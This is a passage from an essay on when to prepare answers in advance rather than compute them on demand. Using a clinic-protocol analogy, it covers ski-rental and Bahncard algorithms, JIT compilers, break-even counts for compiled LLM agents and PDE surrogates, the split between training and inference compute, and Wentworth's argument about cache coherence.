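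The exponent does affect how much a good prior saves. A network that knew from the start which protocols to write would avoid 990 minutes of waiting for each one. The total saving is about 690,000 minutes with an exponent of 1, 240,000 with 1.5 and 80,000 with 2. The saving happens only once for each complaint, however many patients come afterwards.

The theorem assumes that the prior is correct, that the probabilities never change, and that requests are independent. Magarshak acknowledges that real requests shift over time and come in bursts. A wrong prior can reverse the result, because the first store is never revised. Suppose the network chooses its 695 protocols from another country's statistics and never changes the list. If the protocols cover less than about 43% of patients, instead of the 49% the best list would cover, the network spends more time than if it had waited for the hundredth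 patient with each complaint.

A network that keeps counting can still benefit from a much worse prior. It can start with protocols chosen using the prior, then add each missing one when its hundredth patient arrives. Compared with waiting, each useful early protocol saves 990 minutes and each useless one wastes at most 1,000. Using the prior is therefore worthwhile if at least about half of the chosen protocols turn out to be needed.

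Magarshak proposes combining the two kinds of information by treating the prior as a number of earlier requests. Suppose the prior frequency of a complaint is one patient in 1,000, and the network gives this prior the weight of 2,000 patients, two of them with the complaint. If one of the first 10,000 real patients has it, the estimate is 3 in 12,000, or one in 4,000. If ten of the first 100,000 have it, the estimate is 12 in 102,000, or one in 8,500, which is close to the observed frequency of one in 10,000.

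The rule is to keep an answer if its estimated frequency times the cost of recomputing it exceeds the cost of storing it. An answer that nobody has requested lately may still be worth keeping if recomputing it would take a long time. The network could decide whether to write a protocol by using the estimated frequency in the usual break-even test, counting only future patients. But the estimate gives old and new counts equal weight, so after a million patients it would respond very slowly to a change in the true frequency.

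### Answers that expire

Answers can also go out of date. Suppose r patients a day have a given complaint and its protocol stays valid for L days. The protocol then serves rL patients and saves rLs minutes, so it is worth writing only if rLs exceeds F. If the network can't predict when the protocol will expire, L can stand for its average lifetime.

For example, advice for a common fever during an epidemic might need to change every four days, as the infection changes and hospitals fill up, while advice for a rare allergy stays the same for five years.

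| | Epidemic fever | Rare allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients per day | 20 | 0.2 |
| Days the protocol stays valid | 4 | 1,825 |
| Patients per protocol | 80 | 365 |
| Thinking saved (minutes) | 800 | 3,650 |
| Writing (minutes) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Net saving (minutes) | −200 | 2,650 |

The doctors should follow a protocol for the allergy but think through each fever case, even though the fever is a hundred times as common. In the basic model, any complaint that keeps recurring eventually justifies a protocol. A longer horizon doesn't help with the fever, because the network loses another 200 minutes with every new version of the protocol. It should write the fever protocol only if it can produce new versions faster. If revising the old version took 300 minutes, each revision would save a net 500 minutes.

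Expiry also reduces coverage. Suppose the million patients come over ten years and every protocol expires after one year, so each version is available for only 100,000 patients. With an exponent of 1 and a million complaints, 69 protocols are worth keeping up to date instead of 695. Coverage falls from 49% to 33%, and the total time rises from about 6.7 million minutes to 8.3 million.

A Bahncard gives German rail travelers a discount on every ticket until the card expires. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for the Bahncard Problem* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) examines when a traveler who can't foresee future trips should buy one. If a card costs C and reduces every fare to a fraction β of the full fare, it pays for itself when the full fares for trips taken while it is valid reach C/(1 − β). For a protocol, the full fare corresponds to 11 minutes per patient and the reduced fare to 1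 minute, so β is 1/11 and the threshold is 1,100 minutes, or 100 patients.

The best fixed policy based on past trips is to buy a card once the full fares paid within one validity period reach the threshold. Similarly, the network would write a protocol once 100 patients with the complaint have come within L days. This policy has a competitive ratio of 2 − β, or 1.91. Random timing lowers it to e/(e − 1 + β), or 1.50. Both ratios are slightly lower than the earlier ones because they count the 1 minute that every patient takes anyway.

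Adding recent patients to forecast ones is a poor way to use a forecast, because a new protocol can save time only on future patients. If 60 patients came recently and the network forecasts 40 more, the total is 100, but the protocol can help with only 40. Zhao and colleagues instead require past fares and forecast fares to reach the threshold separately. Accurate forecasts then lower the ratio for the clinics only from 1.91 to 1.83, while bad ones can raise it to 1/β, or 11. That is no better than the guarantee for never writing protocols, since thinking afresh takes only 11 times as long as following a protocol.

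The traveler may also be able to choose how long the purchase lasts. *Primal-Dual Online Algorithms for the Parking Permit Problem* (2026) considers permits of several lengths. Longer ones cost less per day but expire on a fixed date, no matter how little the driver uses them. A network might similarly choose between a rough protocol for this month's outbreak and a thorough one that would last years.

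### Faster change

Answers expire sooner when the world changes faster, so thinking on the spot may become more valuable. Before industrialisation, the problems people faced changed slowly, so they did well to follow tradition, old books and their grandparents' advice. As technology advanced faster, such advice went out of date sooner, and people came to value quick intelligence more and accumulated wisdom less. For example, parents now ask their children how to use a phone.

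This argument requires L to fall by a larger factor than r rises. If the clinics saw ten times as many patients a day and protocols expired ten times as soon, each protocol would still serve the same number of patients. Faster thinking doesn't change the break-even count if it speeds up writing protocols and treating patients by the same factor. In the historical examples, L does seem to have fallen by a larger factor than r rose. A rule about when to sow could serve every household in a village for generations, while a family may need to find a particular phone setting only a few times before an update moves it.

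Stored results remain useful even when the effort put into new thinking grows quickly. Suppose a society's stored results lose relevance at 2% a year. If its effort stays constant, the stock of still-relevant results levels off at 50 years' worth of current effort. If effort grows by 2% a year, the stock approaches 25 years' worth of current effort, and if effort grows by 20%, about 4.5 years' worth. Faster growth makes the stock smaller relative to current effort, but the stock keeps growing in absolute terms. Individuals may depend on stored results more than society as a whole does, because each person can use most of what others have worked out but can do only a tiny share of the new thinking.

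### Preparing in batches

The policies above assume that the network can prepare for one type at a time. Someone who trains a machine-learning model usually can't, because a single training run prepares answers for many types at once.

If answers can only be computed as a batch, the batch can be treated as one large computation. Suppose the network can't write separate protocols, but it can write a manual for all complaints in 100,000 minutes, and the manual saves 10 minutes per patient. It should write the manual when the 10,000th patient arrives, counting all complaints together. The total time will again be less than twice the minimum possible, so the network doesn't need to know how often any particular complaint occurs.

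If the network can write both separate protocols and a manual, the choice is harder. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-augmented Online Algorithm for Two-level Ski-rental Problem*, study a customer who can rent items, buy them one by one, or buy a package that covers them all. For each item, their policy counts the demand that no purchase has covered. The customer buys an item when its count reaches the item's price, and buys the package when the sum of the counts, each capped at its item's price, reaches the package's price. The policy's competitive ratio is just under 3.

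Under this policy, two patients with each of 5,000 complaints would be enough for the network to write the manual, although no single complaint would have nearly enough patients to justify its own protocol. The policy must also keep a complaint's patients in the total after the network writes a protocol for that complaint. Zhang and colleagues show that an earlier policy that didn't do this could fail badly when many demands arrive together. If 100 patients with each of 5,000 complaints came at once, a network following that policy would spend 5 million minutes writing 5,000 protocols and never write the manual, which would take 100,000 minutes.

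A package covers every item by definition, but a trained model may do badly on types that were rare in its training data, and demand for the model as a whole is also uncertain. The model's answers are also all updated together, when it is retrained. If a developer retrains it every 90 days, an answer that goes out of date after four days is wrong for the other 86, so the system should compute such answers on the spot or look them up elsewhere.

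Just-in-time compilers, which translate parts of a program into faster machine code while it runs, make a comparable choice for each piece of code. *Understanding and Finding JIT Compiler Performance Bugs* (Yi, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for when to compile a piece of code. It matches the clinics' break-even condition for writing a protocol, with expected future runs in place of patients. *ShareJIT* (2018) points out that nobody can know the final number of runs, so compilers in industry usually wait until a piece of code has run a set number of times before compiling it. It proposes letting several programs share the compiled code, which spreads the work of compiling over more runs, just as pooling patients spreads the work of writing a protocol over more patients.

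Many compilers also prepare in stages. HotSpot, a system for running Java programs, has one compiler that works quickly and another that takes longer but produces faster code. Most code starts in a slow interpreter, moves to the quick compiler if it runs often, and reaches the slower compiler only if it keeps running often. HotSpot adjusts its thresholds for how often code must run when too much code is waiting for compilation. Jikes, a research system described in *Ball-Larus Path Profiling Across Multiple Loop iterations* (2013), has no interpreter, so it compiles everything quickly at first use, then recompiles the parts that run most at up to three higher optimization levels. The clinics could likewise write a one-page draft after 20 patients and a full protocol after several hundred.

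Compilers check whether their earlier decisions still apply. If a function has only ever added small whole numbers, the compiler may produce a fast version that works only for them, with a check that returns the program to slower code if anything else appears. According to Yi and colleagues, this is worthwhile if the probability that the assumption holds, times the time it then saves, exceeds the probability that it fails, times the time lost in switching back. If switching back loses 50 times as much time as the fast version saves, the assumption must hold in more than 98% of runs. Yi and colleagues also examined 191 reports of performance bugs in four compilers and found that such assumptions were a significant source of them.

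A developer can't replace one answer inside a trained network as easily as a compiler replaces one function. But a company could keep a separate store of individual answers beside the model, add an answer when that type of question has come up often enough, delete it when a check fails, and include the lasting ones in the next training run.

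## Break-even points that have been measured

The clinics' break-even count of 100 comes from made-up figures. Measured counts range from about one use to 16 million, and some prepared answers never break even.

Several of the measurements concern agents, programs in which a language model chooses each step of a job, such as which command to run or which button to click. An agent normally works out the steps again every time, even for a routine job. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) and *Agentic Compilation* (Chundru, 2026) instead have the model write a program for the job once and then run that program. *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for jobs that already come with written instructions. *Inference-Time Distillation* (Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) records an expensive model at work and shows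 the recordings to a cheaper one.

The other measurements come from scientific computing, where a trained network called a *surrogate* can replace a solver for partial differential equations. These equations describe how quantities vary in space and time, as in a flowing fluid. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and adds new measurements. *No Free Lunch in Flow Surrogates under Time-Varying Boundary Conditions* (Winkler and Stoll, 2026) compares surrogates for two flows. All six papers are preprints.

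| Case | Up-front cost | Saving per use | Break-even count | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls (Trooskens and colleagues) | 9,600 tokens | 552 tokens | 17 | Failed compilations, recognizing the case |
| Collecting web data (Chundru) | Up to $0.09 | $0.03–0.30 (estimated) | 1–4 | Human review, page changes |
| Skills, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Ni and colleagues) | $0.77 | $0.74 | 1.1 | Finding the right program |
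| Skills, Claude Opus 4.8 (Ni and colleagues) | $1.33 | $0.91 | 1.5 | Finding the right program |
| Household tasks (Sarukkai and colleagues) | $29.50 | $0.035 | 843 | Searching the recordings |
| Tasks in apps (Sarukkai and colleagues) | $86.73 | $0.42 | 207 | Searching, lower success rate |
| Polishing film (Winkler and Stoll) | 789 hours | 11 hours | 70 | Apparently validation and test simulations |
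| Wake of a cylinder (Winkler and Stoll) | 498 hours | 0.77 hours | 646 | Apparently validation and test simulations |
| Turbulence study (Huang and colleagues) | 12 hours | 2.2 seconds | 20,000 | Any tuning |
| Flow through porous material (Huang and colleagues) | About 250 seconds | 8.2 milliseconds | 31,000 | Tuning |
| Heat conduction (Huang and colleagues) | 6.9 hours | 1.5 milliseconds | 16 million | Preparing the network's input |

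Chundru gives no break-even count, so the one in the table follows from his cost estimates. The figures for skills are averages per task.

### Programs that replace a model's reasoning

Trooskens and colleagues used 400 questions from a benchmark in which a model must choose the right function and fill in its inputs. Answering a question directly took 552 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models read and write). Writing a program took 9,600 tokens and running it took none, so the program saves tokens after about 17 uses.

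The break-even count can differ when measured in money instead of tokens, because each output token costs five times as much as an input token. At the prices in *Compiled AI*, a direct answer costs about 2.2 cents. The 9,600 tokens cost 14 cents if they are all input and 72 cents if they are all output, so the break-even point is between 7 and 34 uses.

The system failed to produce a correct program for 16 of the 400 questions. If each failure took as many tokens as a success, the average per working program rises to 10,000 tokens and the break-even count to 18. A more serious problem is that the test doesn't show whether any of the programs could answer a second question of the same kind. The system ran one compilation per question, which suggests that it wrote a separate program for each.

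Trooskens and colleagues also tried the method on 5,680 invoices. Programs without a language model found 20% of the key fields correctly, while the model found 80%. A program that called the model only to read the fields also found 80%. It took 57 seconds to compile and then a median of 2.7 seconds per invoice, while the model alone took 6.3 seconds. At those speeds, the program saves time overall after 16 invoices. But about a tenth of the invoices needed retries, some very long, and the program's mean time was 10.3 seconds. If the model's mean is close to 6.3 seconds, the program never saves time overall.

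Chundru's main example is collecting five details from each of 500 business profiles on the web. An agent that read the page again at every step would call the model 2,500 times. Chundru estimates that this would cost $150, or $15 if the agent could avoid 90% of the repeated work. Compiling took one call, which cost between 0.2 and 9.2 cents depending on the model. Even at 9.2 cents, compiling would pay for itself within the first profile compared with the $150 agent, and by the fourth compared with the $15 agent.

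The setup of this comparison favors compiling. The $150 agent reads 20,000 tokens of raw page at each step, while the compiler receives a cleaned-up page of 10,000 to 12,000. Giving both the same page would cut the agent's cost by 40% or more. Chundru's design also requires a person to check each program before it runs. If that took two minutes at $30 an hour, it would add $1 to the up-front cost and raise the break-even point against the cheaper agent from about 3 profiles to 36. Between 6% and 20% of compilations failed, though the highest rate comes from only ten attempts.

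Chundru claims that the cost of compiling stays constant however often the program runs. But programs expire, as protocols do, and must be recompiled whenever a change to the page breaks them, so the total cost still grows over time, though much more slowly than the agent's. Chundru accepts that the cost depends on how often pages change, but asserts without measurement that major redesigns happen only once or twice a year. At two redesigns a year, each program would last for about 180 runs of a daily job but only two runs of a quarterly one.

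If a program stops because it can't find a button, the failure shows that the page has changed. But if a redesign swaps two columns of numbers, the program may keep running and collect the wrong one. Chundru's system checks that results have the expected format, but this check can miss the error because both columns may use the same format.

Ni and colleagues tested their method on 87 tasks, each with a *skill*, a package of instructions and files. They first had the model compile a program from the skill and the request alone. Including compilation, this approach used 1.24 times as many tokens per task as following the instructions directly, and it used more tokens on 58 of the 84 tasks that finished in time. The model had to guess details it could have learned only by doing the job. Programs failed visibly on 32 tasks and returned a wrong answer without reporting an error on 10 others.

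Ni and colleagues then let the agent do each task once and compiled the record of what it did into a program. They replayed each program and had the model repair it if it failed. When the same request came again, the agent used 81% fewer tokens with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 74% fewer with Claude Opus 4.8, and succeeded about as often. Compiling all 87 tasks, including failed attempts, cost $67 with Sonnet and $116 with Opus. Reusing every program once saved $64 and $79, respectively.

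The break-even counts are low because compiling a job takes about as much work as doing it once. The first run doesn't count as extra up-front work because the agent had to do the job anyway, as with Michie's card index.

The totals make compilation look better than it is for a typical task. For the 87 tasks combined, reusing each program once saves at least as many tokens as compilation used, but this is true of only 67 individual tasks with Sonnet and 39 with Opus. In dollars, the median task breaks even after 1.3 reuses with Sonnet and 2.2 with Opus. A few long tasks account for much of the saving, so someone with mostly short tasks would have to reuse each program more often to break even.

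Ni and colleagues also changed the requests for 24 tasks the agent had already done successfully. When the change affected the input or a stated parameter, the programs still saved 82% of tokens with Sonnet and 72% with Opus, and success rates held up. But three of the Sonnet programs had kept details of the original request and gave wrong answers. In all these tests the agent received the right program for its task. An agent with thousands of programs would have to find the right one, a step that gave PRODIGY trouble.

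### Recordings of an expensive model

Sarukkai and colleagues used an expensive model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the teacher and a cheap one, GPT-4.1-mini, as the student. They recorded the teacher doing 500 tasks in a simulated household and 147 in simulated apps such as email and calendars. At each step of a new task, their system gives the student similar steps from the recordings and samples three answers from it. If the answers disagree, the teacher takes that step.

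In the household, the recordings reduced the cost per task from 5.9 cents to 2.4 and raised the success rate from 89% to 96%. They cost $29.50, so they pay for themselves after 843 tasks. In the apps, the cost per task fell from 59 cents to 17, and they break even after 207 tasks.

Neither experiment ran long enough to reach its break-even point. The 134 tasks in the household test cost about $33, including the recordings, compared with $8 for the teacher alone. The 168 tasks in the app test cost about $115, compared with $99 for the teacher alone. The method would therefore save money only if many more tasks arrived and the same recordings were equally useful for them.

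A smaller set of recordings would pay for itself much sooner. With 20 household recordings and no help from the teacher, the student's cost per task was 58% of the teacher's, and with 500 it was 43%. The first 20 recordings cost $1.18 and pay for themselves after about 48 tasks. The other 480 cost $28.32 and save less than a cent more per task, so they take about 3,200 tasks to pay for themselves, though their contribution to the success rate might justify them sooner.

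In the apps, the success rate fell from 83% to 66%. The break-even count of 207 doesn't include this loss, which is an amortization gap. If a completed task is worth v dollars, the net saving per task is 0.42 − 0.17v dollars. When v is $1, the saving is 25 cents and the break-even count rises to about 350. If a completed task is worth more than about $2.50, the recordings never pay for themselves.

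Sarukkai and colleagues had another language model examine 53 app tasks that the student failed on its own and the teacher completed. It attributed 33 of the failures to examples that lacked something the student needed. In one task, the student had to delete songs from a queue, but its examples only showed how to view the queue. A language model's judgment of causes is weak evidence, but it suggests that many of the new tasks contained steps the recordings didn't adequately cover.

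### Simulations as training data

A surrogate usually learns from simulations that the conventional solver has run. If the solver takes time c per simulation, the surrogate takes time a, and training uses M simulations, then preparing the surrogate takes at least Mc, and each use saves c − a, which is less than c. The surrogate must therefore be used more than M times to break even, no matter how fast it is. Huang and colleagues state this lower bound, which holds only if each training simulation takes at least as long as the simulation that the surrogate replaces. If faster simulations are good enough for training, the bound is lower, and if the simulations already exist for another purpose, the time spent running them doesn't count.

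For Winkler and Stoll's two flows, the number of training simulations almost entirely determines the break-even count. The first flow is the thin film of liquid between a computer chip wafer and the pad that polishes it. A simulation takes about 11 hours, while training the best surrogate took less than half an hour. Although the surrogate runs about 44,000 times as fast as the solver, its break-even count is about 70, almost exactly the number of training simulations. The second flow is the wake behind a cylinder, where a simulation takes 0.77 hours and the break-even count is 646.

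The up-front totals of 789 and 498 hours correspond to about 70 and 645 simulations, but the two data sets contain 100 and 920. The rest were presumably used for validation and testing. Counting them would raise the break-even points to about 100 and 922. Leaving them out is hard to justify, because the tests were needed to choose a surrogate. For example, of the eight designs, the one that performed best on the film almost completely lost the wake's oscillation, although its average error on the wake looked moderate.

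When simulations are quick, training takes up most of the up-front time. Huang and colleagues measured this for fluid seeping through a porous material, using a surrogate called a Fourier neural operator. On a grid of 64 by 64 points, the solver took 8.9 milliseconds per simulation and the surrogate took 0.68. Running the 1,000 simulations for the training data took about 9 seconds, but training the surrogate took about four minutes, as long as some 27,500 simulations. The surrogate had to be used 31,000 times to make up for the time spent preparing it.

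Huang and colleagues calculate that making the surrogate ten times faster would reduce the break-even count to about 3,800. A faster network also trains faster, because training consists largely of running the network repeatedly. If training time were fixed, the same speed-up would lower the count by only 7%, because the surrogate already saves most of the solver's time.

With 1,000 training simulations, a finer grid raised the break-even count from 31,000 on the coarsest grid to 150,000 at 256 by 256 points and 920,000 at 512 by 512. The finer grid slowed the surrogate, but its error, between 0.6% and 0.8%, depended mainly on the amount of training data, so the solver could still match it on a coarse grid. With 500 or fewer training simulations on the finest grid, the surrogate took longer than a solver of equal accuracy, so it could never break even. These figures come from one equation,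 with an untuned surrogate running on a graphics processor and the solver on a single processor core.

Even past the break-even point, a surrogate that is much faster than the solver can save little time overall. In the original paper on the Fourier neural operator, one application required 30,000 simulations of a turbulent flow. The surrogate took 0.005 seconds per simulation and the solver took 2.2, so the surrogate was 440 times faster. But generating data and training took about 12 hours, which put the break-even point at 20,000 simulations. The whole study took about 12 hours with the surrogate and just over 18 with the solver, so the surrogate was only about 1.5 times faster overall.

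The heat-conduction case in the table has the opposite problem, since the solver takes only 4.35 milliseconds. The surrogate's network takes 2.82 milliseconds, so it would need 16 million uses to make up for 6.9 hours of training. Preparing the network's input raises the total to 28 milliseconds, so in practice the surrogate never breaks even. Huang and colleagues caution that the method might still save time on problems that take longer to solve.

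The saving per use also depends on the solver chosen for comparison. Huang and colleagues cite an audit by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver on problems related to fluids. Of these, 60 used a weak solver for the comparison. A competent solver might take a tenth of the time, which would reduce the saving per use to a tenth or less and could eliminate it.

Some older methods prepare answers from fewer simulations. A *reduced basis* method approximates every solution as a combination of a few basic patterns, which it extracts from a sample of solutions. Estimates are often based on about 30 patterns. For the porous material, however, Huang and colleagues found that the method needed 125 to 335 patterns and 500 to 1,000 sample solutions to match the surrogate. It also had to reassemble the solver's equations for each new material, which limited the speed-up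 to about 20 times. The method is a strong competitor when solutions share a simpler structure, which a planner can check by counting the patterns needed.

### Warm starts

Scientific computing also has mixed methods like Amos's semi-amortised models. In a *warm start*, a network supplies a first guess and a conventional solver improves it. Suppose a solver takes 9 milliseconds to reduce an error of 100% to one part in a million, and each of its steps reduces the error by the same factor. A network that supplies a guess with a 1% error has done two of the six tenfold reductions, so the solver needs only 6 milliseconds. If the network takes 0.7 milliseconds, the warm start saves 2.3 milliseconds, compared with 8.3 if the guess were good enough to use directly. For the same up-front computation, the break-even count is therefore about 3.6 times as high. Reducing the guess's error from 1% to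 0.1% would save only another 1.5 milliseconds.

A closer combination may do better. Huang and colleagues describe HINTS, which alternates between a trained network and a simple conventional method. The network is good at removing errors that vary smoothly across space, and the conventional method removes fine-grained ones. Together they reached the computer's full precision on problems where each method alone stalled or diverged. Huang and colleagues still consider the evidence for learned iterative solvers weaker than the evidence for other mixed methods, and they recommend keeping a conventional solver as a fallback.

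### Training a model for its whole lifetime

Training a language model is preparation on a much larger scale. The developer pays for training once, and then for every token the model processes. By a common approximation, training takes 6 arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token, and using the model takes 2 per parameter for each token. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.)

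A developer can often reach the same average quality with a smaller model by training it on more data. If the larger model has P₁ parameters and D₁ training tokens, and the smaller has P₂ and D₂, the extra training takes 6(P₂D₂ − P₁D₁) operations and saves 2(P₁ − P₂) on every later token. The break-even number of tokens is therefore

n\* = 3(P₂D₂ − P₁D₁) / (P₁ − P₂)

If a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens is as good as one with 50 billion trained on 6 trillion, the smaller model takes more compute to train but less to run. The savings offset the extra training compute once users have processed 6 trillion tokens.

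The developer can choose among many such pairs. Suppose that ten times as much computing for training allows a tenfold reduction in the computing per token, at the same quality. Training computing F times computing per token is then a constant, K, and with N tokens over the model's lifetime the total is

F + NK/F

This total is lowest when its two terms are equal. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, has argued on these grounds that developers should use roughly as much computing for training as for inference (running the model for users). The equal split depends on how much extra training reduces the computing needed per token. If ten times the training reduced it only by a factor of about three (the square root of ten), training should take about a third of the total instead of half. Like the split between writing protocols and thinking through the tail, the optimal ratio doesn't depend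 on the number of users.

The right amount of training depends on demand, which the developer has to guess. Suppose lifetime demand is equally likely to be 1 unit or 100, and computing is measured in units that make K equal 1.

| Demand planned for | Training | Total if demand is 1 | Total if demand is 100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 101 | 51.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 34.8 | 19.1 |
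| 50.5 (the average) | 7.1 | 7.2 | 21.2 | 14.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 10.1 | 20 | 15.1 |

Planning for average demand gives the lowest average total, because the total rises linearly with demand for any given amount of training. Planning for 10 units keeps the total to at most about 1.7 times what it would be with perfect foresight in either case.

A developer who can train twice does better than any row of the table. The developer can start with 1 unit of training, then train a second model with 10 units if demand passes 1 unit. The total is then 2 if demand is low and 21.9 if it is high, or about 12 on average. The clinics wait before writing a protocol for the same reason.

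These formulas use the number of tokens but not their content. Six trillion tokens might answer the same few thousand questions over and over, or hardly ever answer the same question twice. The break-even count is the same in both cases, although the developer could save far more by storing answers in the first. A developer therefore can't use the formulas to decide which types of question to prepare for, or to estimate how many will remain in the tail.

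They also assume that two models with the same average quality are equally useful, but an average can hide failures on rare cases, as it did for Chan and colleagues' agents, or on hard ones. In the app tests, the cheaper system succeeded 91% of the time on the easiest tasks, close to the teacher's 96%, but 43% of the time on the hardest, compared with the teacher's 71%.

### Correcting a break-even count

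Most of the counts in the table assume that preparation succeeds, that someone already knows it works, and that every later case is of the prepared type and arrives labelled as such. A planner can relax these assumptions together. Let p be the share of attempts at preparation that succeed, V the cost of generating test cases and checking the result, q the share of later cases that the prepared answer fits, and r the cost of checking whether it fits, which every case incurs. If each failed attempt costs as much as a successful one, the break-even count is

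(F/p + V) / (qs − r)

F has to include the resources used to generate any training data. The count now covers all later cases, including those that turn out to need a fresh answer.

The program that answers function calls has an F of 9,600 tokens and an s of 552. Its success rate of 96% raises the first term to 10,000 tokens. If testing it requires ten direct answers for comparison (5,520 tokens), it fits half of later questions, and checking each question takes 100 tokens, then it saves an average of 176 tokens per question and breaks even after 88 questions instead of 17.

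Most of this increase comes from the lower average saving per question. Failed attempts and testing alone would raise the break-even count only to 28. If the program fitted a quarter of later questions, the count would be about 410, and if it fitted fewer than 18%, checking would use more tokens than the program saved. A low break-even count can therefore be misleading when nobody has measured how many later questions the program fits.

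## Coherence computed in advance, on the spot, or not at all

Until now, the network could judge each answer by itself, from how long it took to produce and how well it suited the patient. Coherence can't be judged that way because it is a relation among decisions. Suppose a doctor prefers injections to exercises for a patient's back pain, tablets to injections, and exercises to tablets. She may have a reason for each preference, but together they form a cycle. If she keeps acting on them, the patient will keep changing treatment without making progress.

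Probabilities can also clash. If the doctor thinks there is a 30% chance that the patient will need surgery and an 80% chance that he won't, she should be willing to pay 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if he needs it and 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if he doesn't. She would pay $1.10 for both and get back $1 whether or not he needs surgery. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) sets out two theorems about such failures. De Finetti proved that probabilities rule out a sure loss exactly when they all fit a single probability distribution. Afriat proved that a buyer's purchases at different prices are free of circles exactly when they could all come from maximising one utility function, a score for how much the buyer wants each bundle of goods.

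The work of making protocols coherent grows faster than the number of protocols, because they have to be compared with each other. With a million types and a Zipf exponent of 1, 695 protocols are worth writing, and they form about 241,000 pairs. If comparing two protocols takes a minute, comparing every pair takes about a third as long as writing the protocols. With 10,000 protocols, it takes 50 million minutes, five times as long as writing them. Comparing pairs also isn't enough to ensure coherence, since the doctor's three preferences are inconsistent together even though any two of them are consistent.

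The number of relations between decisions matters even when the number of decisions stays the same. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked a language model for sets of eight forecasts about a stock's returns on two days. They measured incoherence as the profit per dollar staked that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. This profit was about 0.2 cents higher when some forecasts had to add up to another than when the set contained fewer such links.

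An agent can avoid most of this work by computing values in advance instead of choices. If the network scores each of 1,000 treatments and always picks the one with the higher score, its choices can't form a cycle, and the 1,000 scores determine its choice for all 499,500 pairs.

### Stored values that agree with each other

In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, the researcher John Wentworth explains coherence with a program that computes the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), where each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. The program finds a number by calling itself to find the previous two. This repeats so much work that computing entry 30, counting from zero, takes about 2.7 million calls. If the program stores each result in a cache, like Michie's card index, it computes each of the 31 entries only once.

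Suppose someone tampers with the Fibonacci cache so that three consecutive entries read 3, 5 and 11. The error is visible without looking at the other entries, because 3 + 5 is 8. Wentworth calls a cache coherent when every small group of entries satisfies the relation it is supposed to satisfy, so that recomputing any stored value from the other stored values would give the same number. If the Fibonacci cache is coherent and its first two entries are 1, every entry is correct.

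The check takes only one addition, but it doesn't show which of the three entries is wrong. It can also miss later errors that follow from the first. If the program continued from the false 11, the next entries would be 16 and 27, which would pass the check even though both are wrong. A list that began 2, 1, 3, 4, 7 would pass every check except the one on its starting values.

Wentworth then applies the idea to a game. The player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns to change it. On each turn, the player can double the number if it is divisible by 5, add 2, subtract 1, or apply a rule that halves an even number and turns an odd number n into 3n + 1. A move that doesn't apply, or that would take the number out of the range, changes nothing. The score depends only on the final number.

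There are about a million sequences of moves to try from one starting number. The player can instead work backwards and cache the best final score still reachable from each number at each turn. This covers every starting number with only 1,000 entries, each found by comparing four moves. From 23, for example, the four moves lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so the value stored for 23 after five turns must equal the highest of the values stored for those four numbers after six turns. If those values are 40, 55, 38 and 90, the entry for 23 should be 90, and an entry of 60 would make the cache incoherent.

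The scores of the final numbers appear only in the last column of the cache. All the earlier entries must satisfy the same relation, the *Bellman equation*, whichever final numbers the player wants. So if an agent's stored values violate this equation, an observer can tell that they don't serve any goal about final outcomes, even without knowing the agent's goal.

People also seem to store values for things that are only means to an end. Someone hears that broccoli is healthy and comes to value broccoli. But they may pick up the idea that spreading a certain message is very important, even if spreading it does nothing for what they ultimately want. A person with such a corrupted value will do worse only when that value affects a choice.

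Wentworth finally drops the assumption that the agent stores values, and looks only at the agent's choices. Suppose the agent always trades a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie. No set of values can put each item above the one it replaces, so the choices make sense only if all three have the same value. With enough cycles like this, everything must have the same value, and the agent can't be pursuing any outcome.

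### Replies to the cache argument

The argument applies only to goals about final outcomes. In the comments on the essay, a reader asked why the distant future should differ from the near future. The reply was that any stored values are coherent if the agent may also care about what happens at each step. In the game, for example, the entry of 60 could be correct if moving from 23 at that moment carried a penalty of 30.

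One commenter objected that Wentworth seemed to leave nothing between an agent that coherently pursues a distant goal and something as uninteresting as a rock. Someone may want both to get out of debt eventually and to act honorably at every step, and their choices may look incoherent to an observer who counts only the money. Another commenter pointed out that animals, companies and states do most of their optimizing inside a boundary, such as a skin, an office or a border. Keeping such a boundary usually serves some later purpose, so this doesn't refute Wentworth's argument.

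A more damaging reply is that coherence constrains an agent only after someone has decided which situations count as the same. If an agent can never return to an earlier situation, and only one path leads to each, any fixed way of choosing is coherent, because we can assign high values to the situations it passes through and low values to all others. A language model that adds one piece of text at a time is in this position if we count the whole text so far as its situation. Every language model is then coherent, which the commenter found unsatisfying. Similarly, if the clinics described each patient by a complete medical history, a patient who returned to exercises after injections and tablets would be in a new situation, and the circle would disappear from the records.

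Wentworth also leaves out probability and approximation, though he expects the argument to hold approximately for approximately coherent agents. For the ten-turn game, we can derive a limit on the loss. If every stored value is within 1 point of the correct one, a player who always moves to the highest stored value loses at most 2 points per turn, or 20 over the whole game, so slight incoherence may be worth tolerating.

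### When to tolerate incoherence

The network now has three ways to handle a type of decision. It can prepare an answer from one consistent set of values, which takes *F* minutes at the start and *a* minutes per use. Its doctors can compare each new choice with related ones as it arises, which takes *c* minutes. Or they can answer without comparing and accept the resulting clashes, for an expected loss equivalent to *ℓ* minutes per decision, including the few seconds the answer takes.

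If N × p_i patients have complaint i, the three totals are F + N × p_i × a for preparing, N × p_i × c for thinking afresh and N × p_i × ℓ for tolerating. When ℓ is below c, tolerating incoherence beats thinking afresh however many patients come. A protocol then has to compete with tolerance, so it is worth writing only if

N × p_i × (ℓ − a) > F

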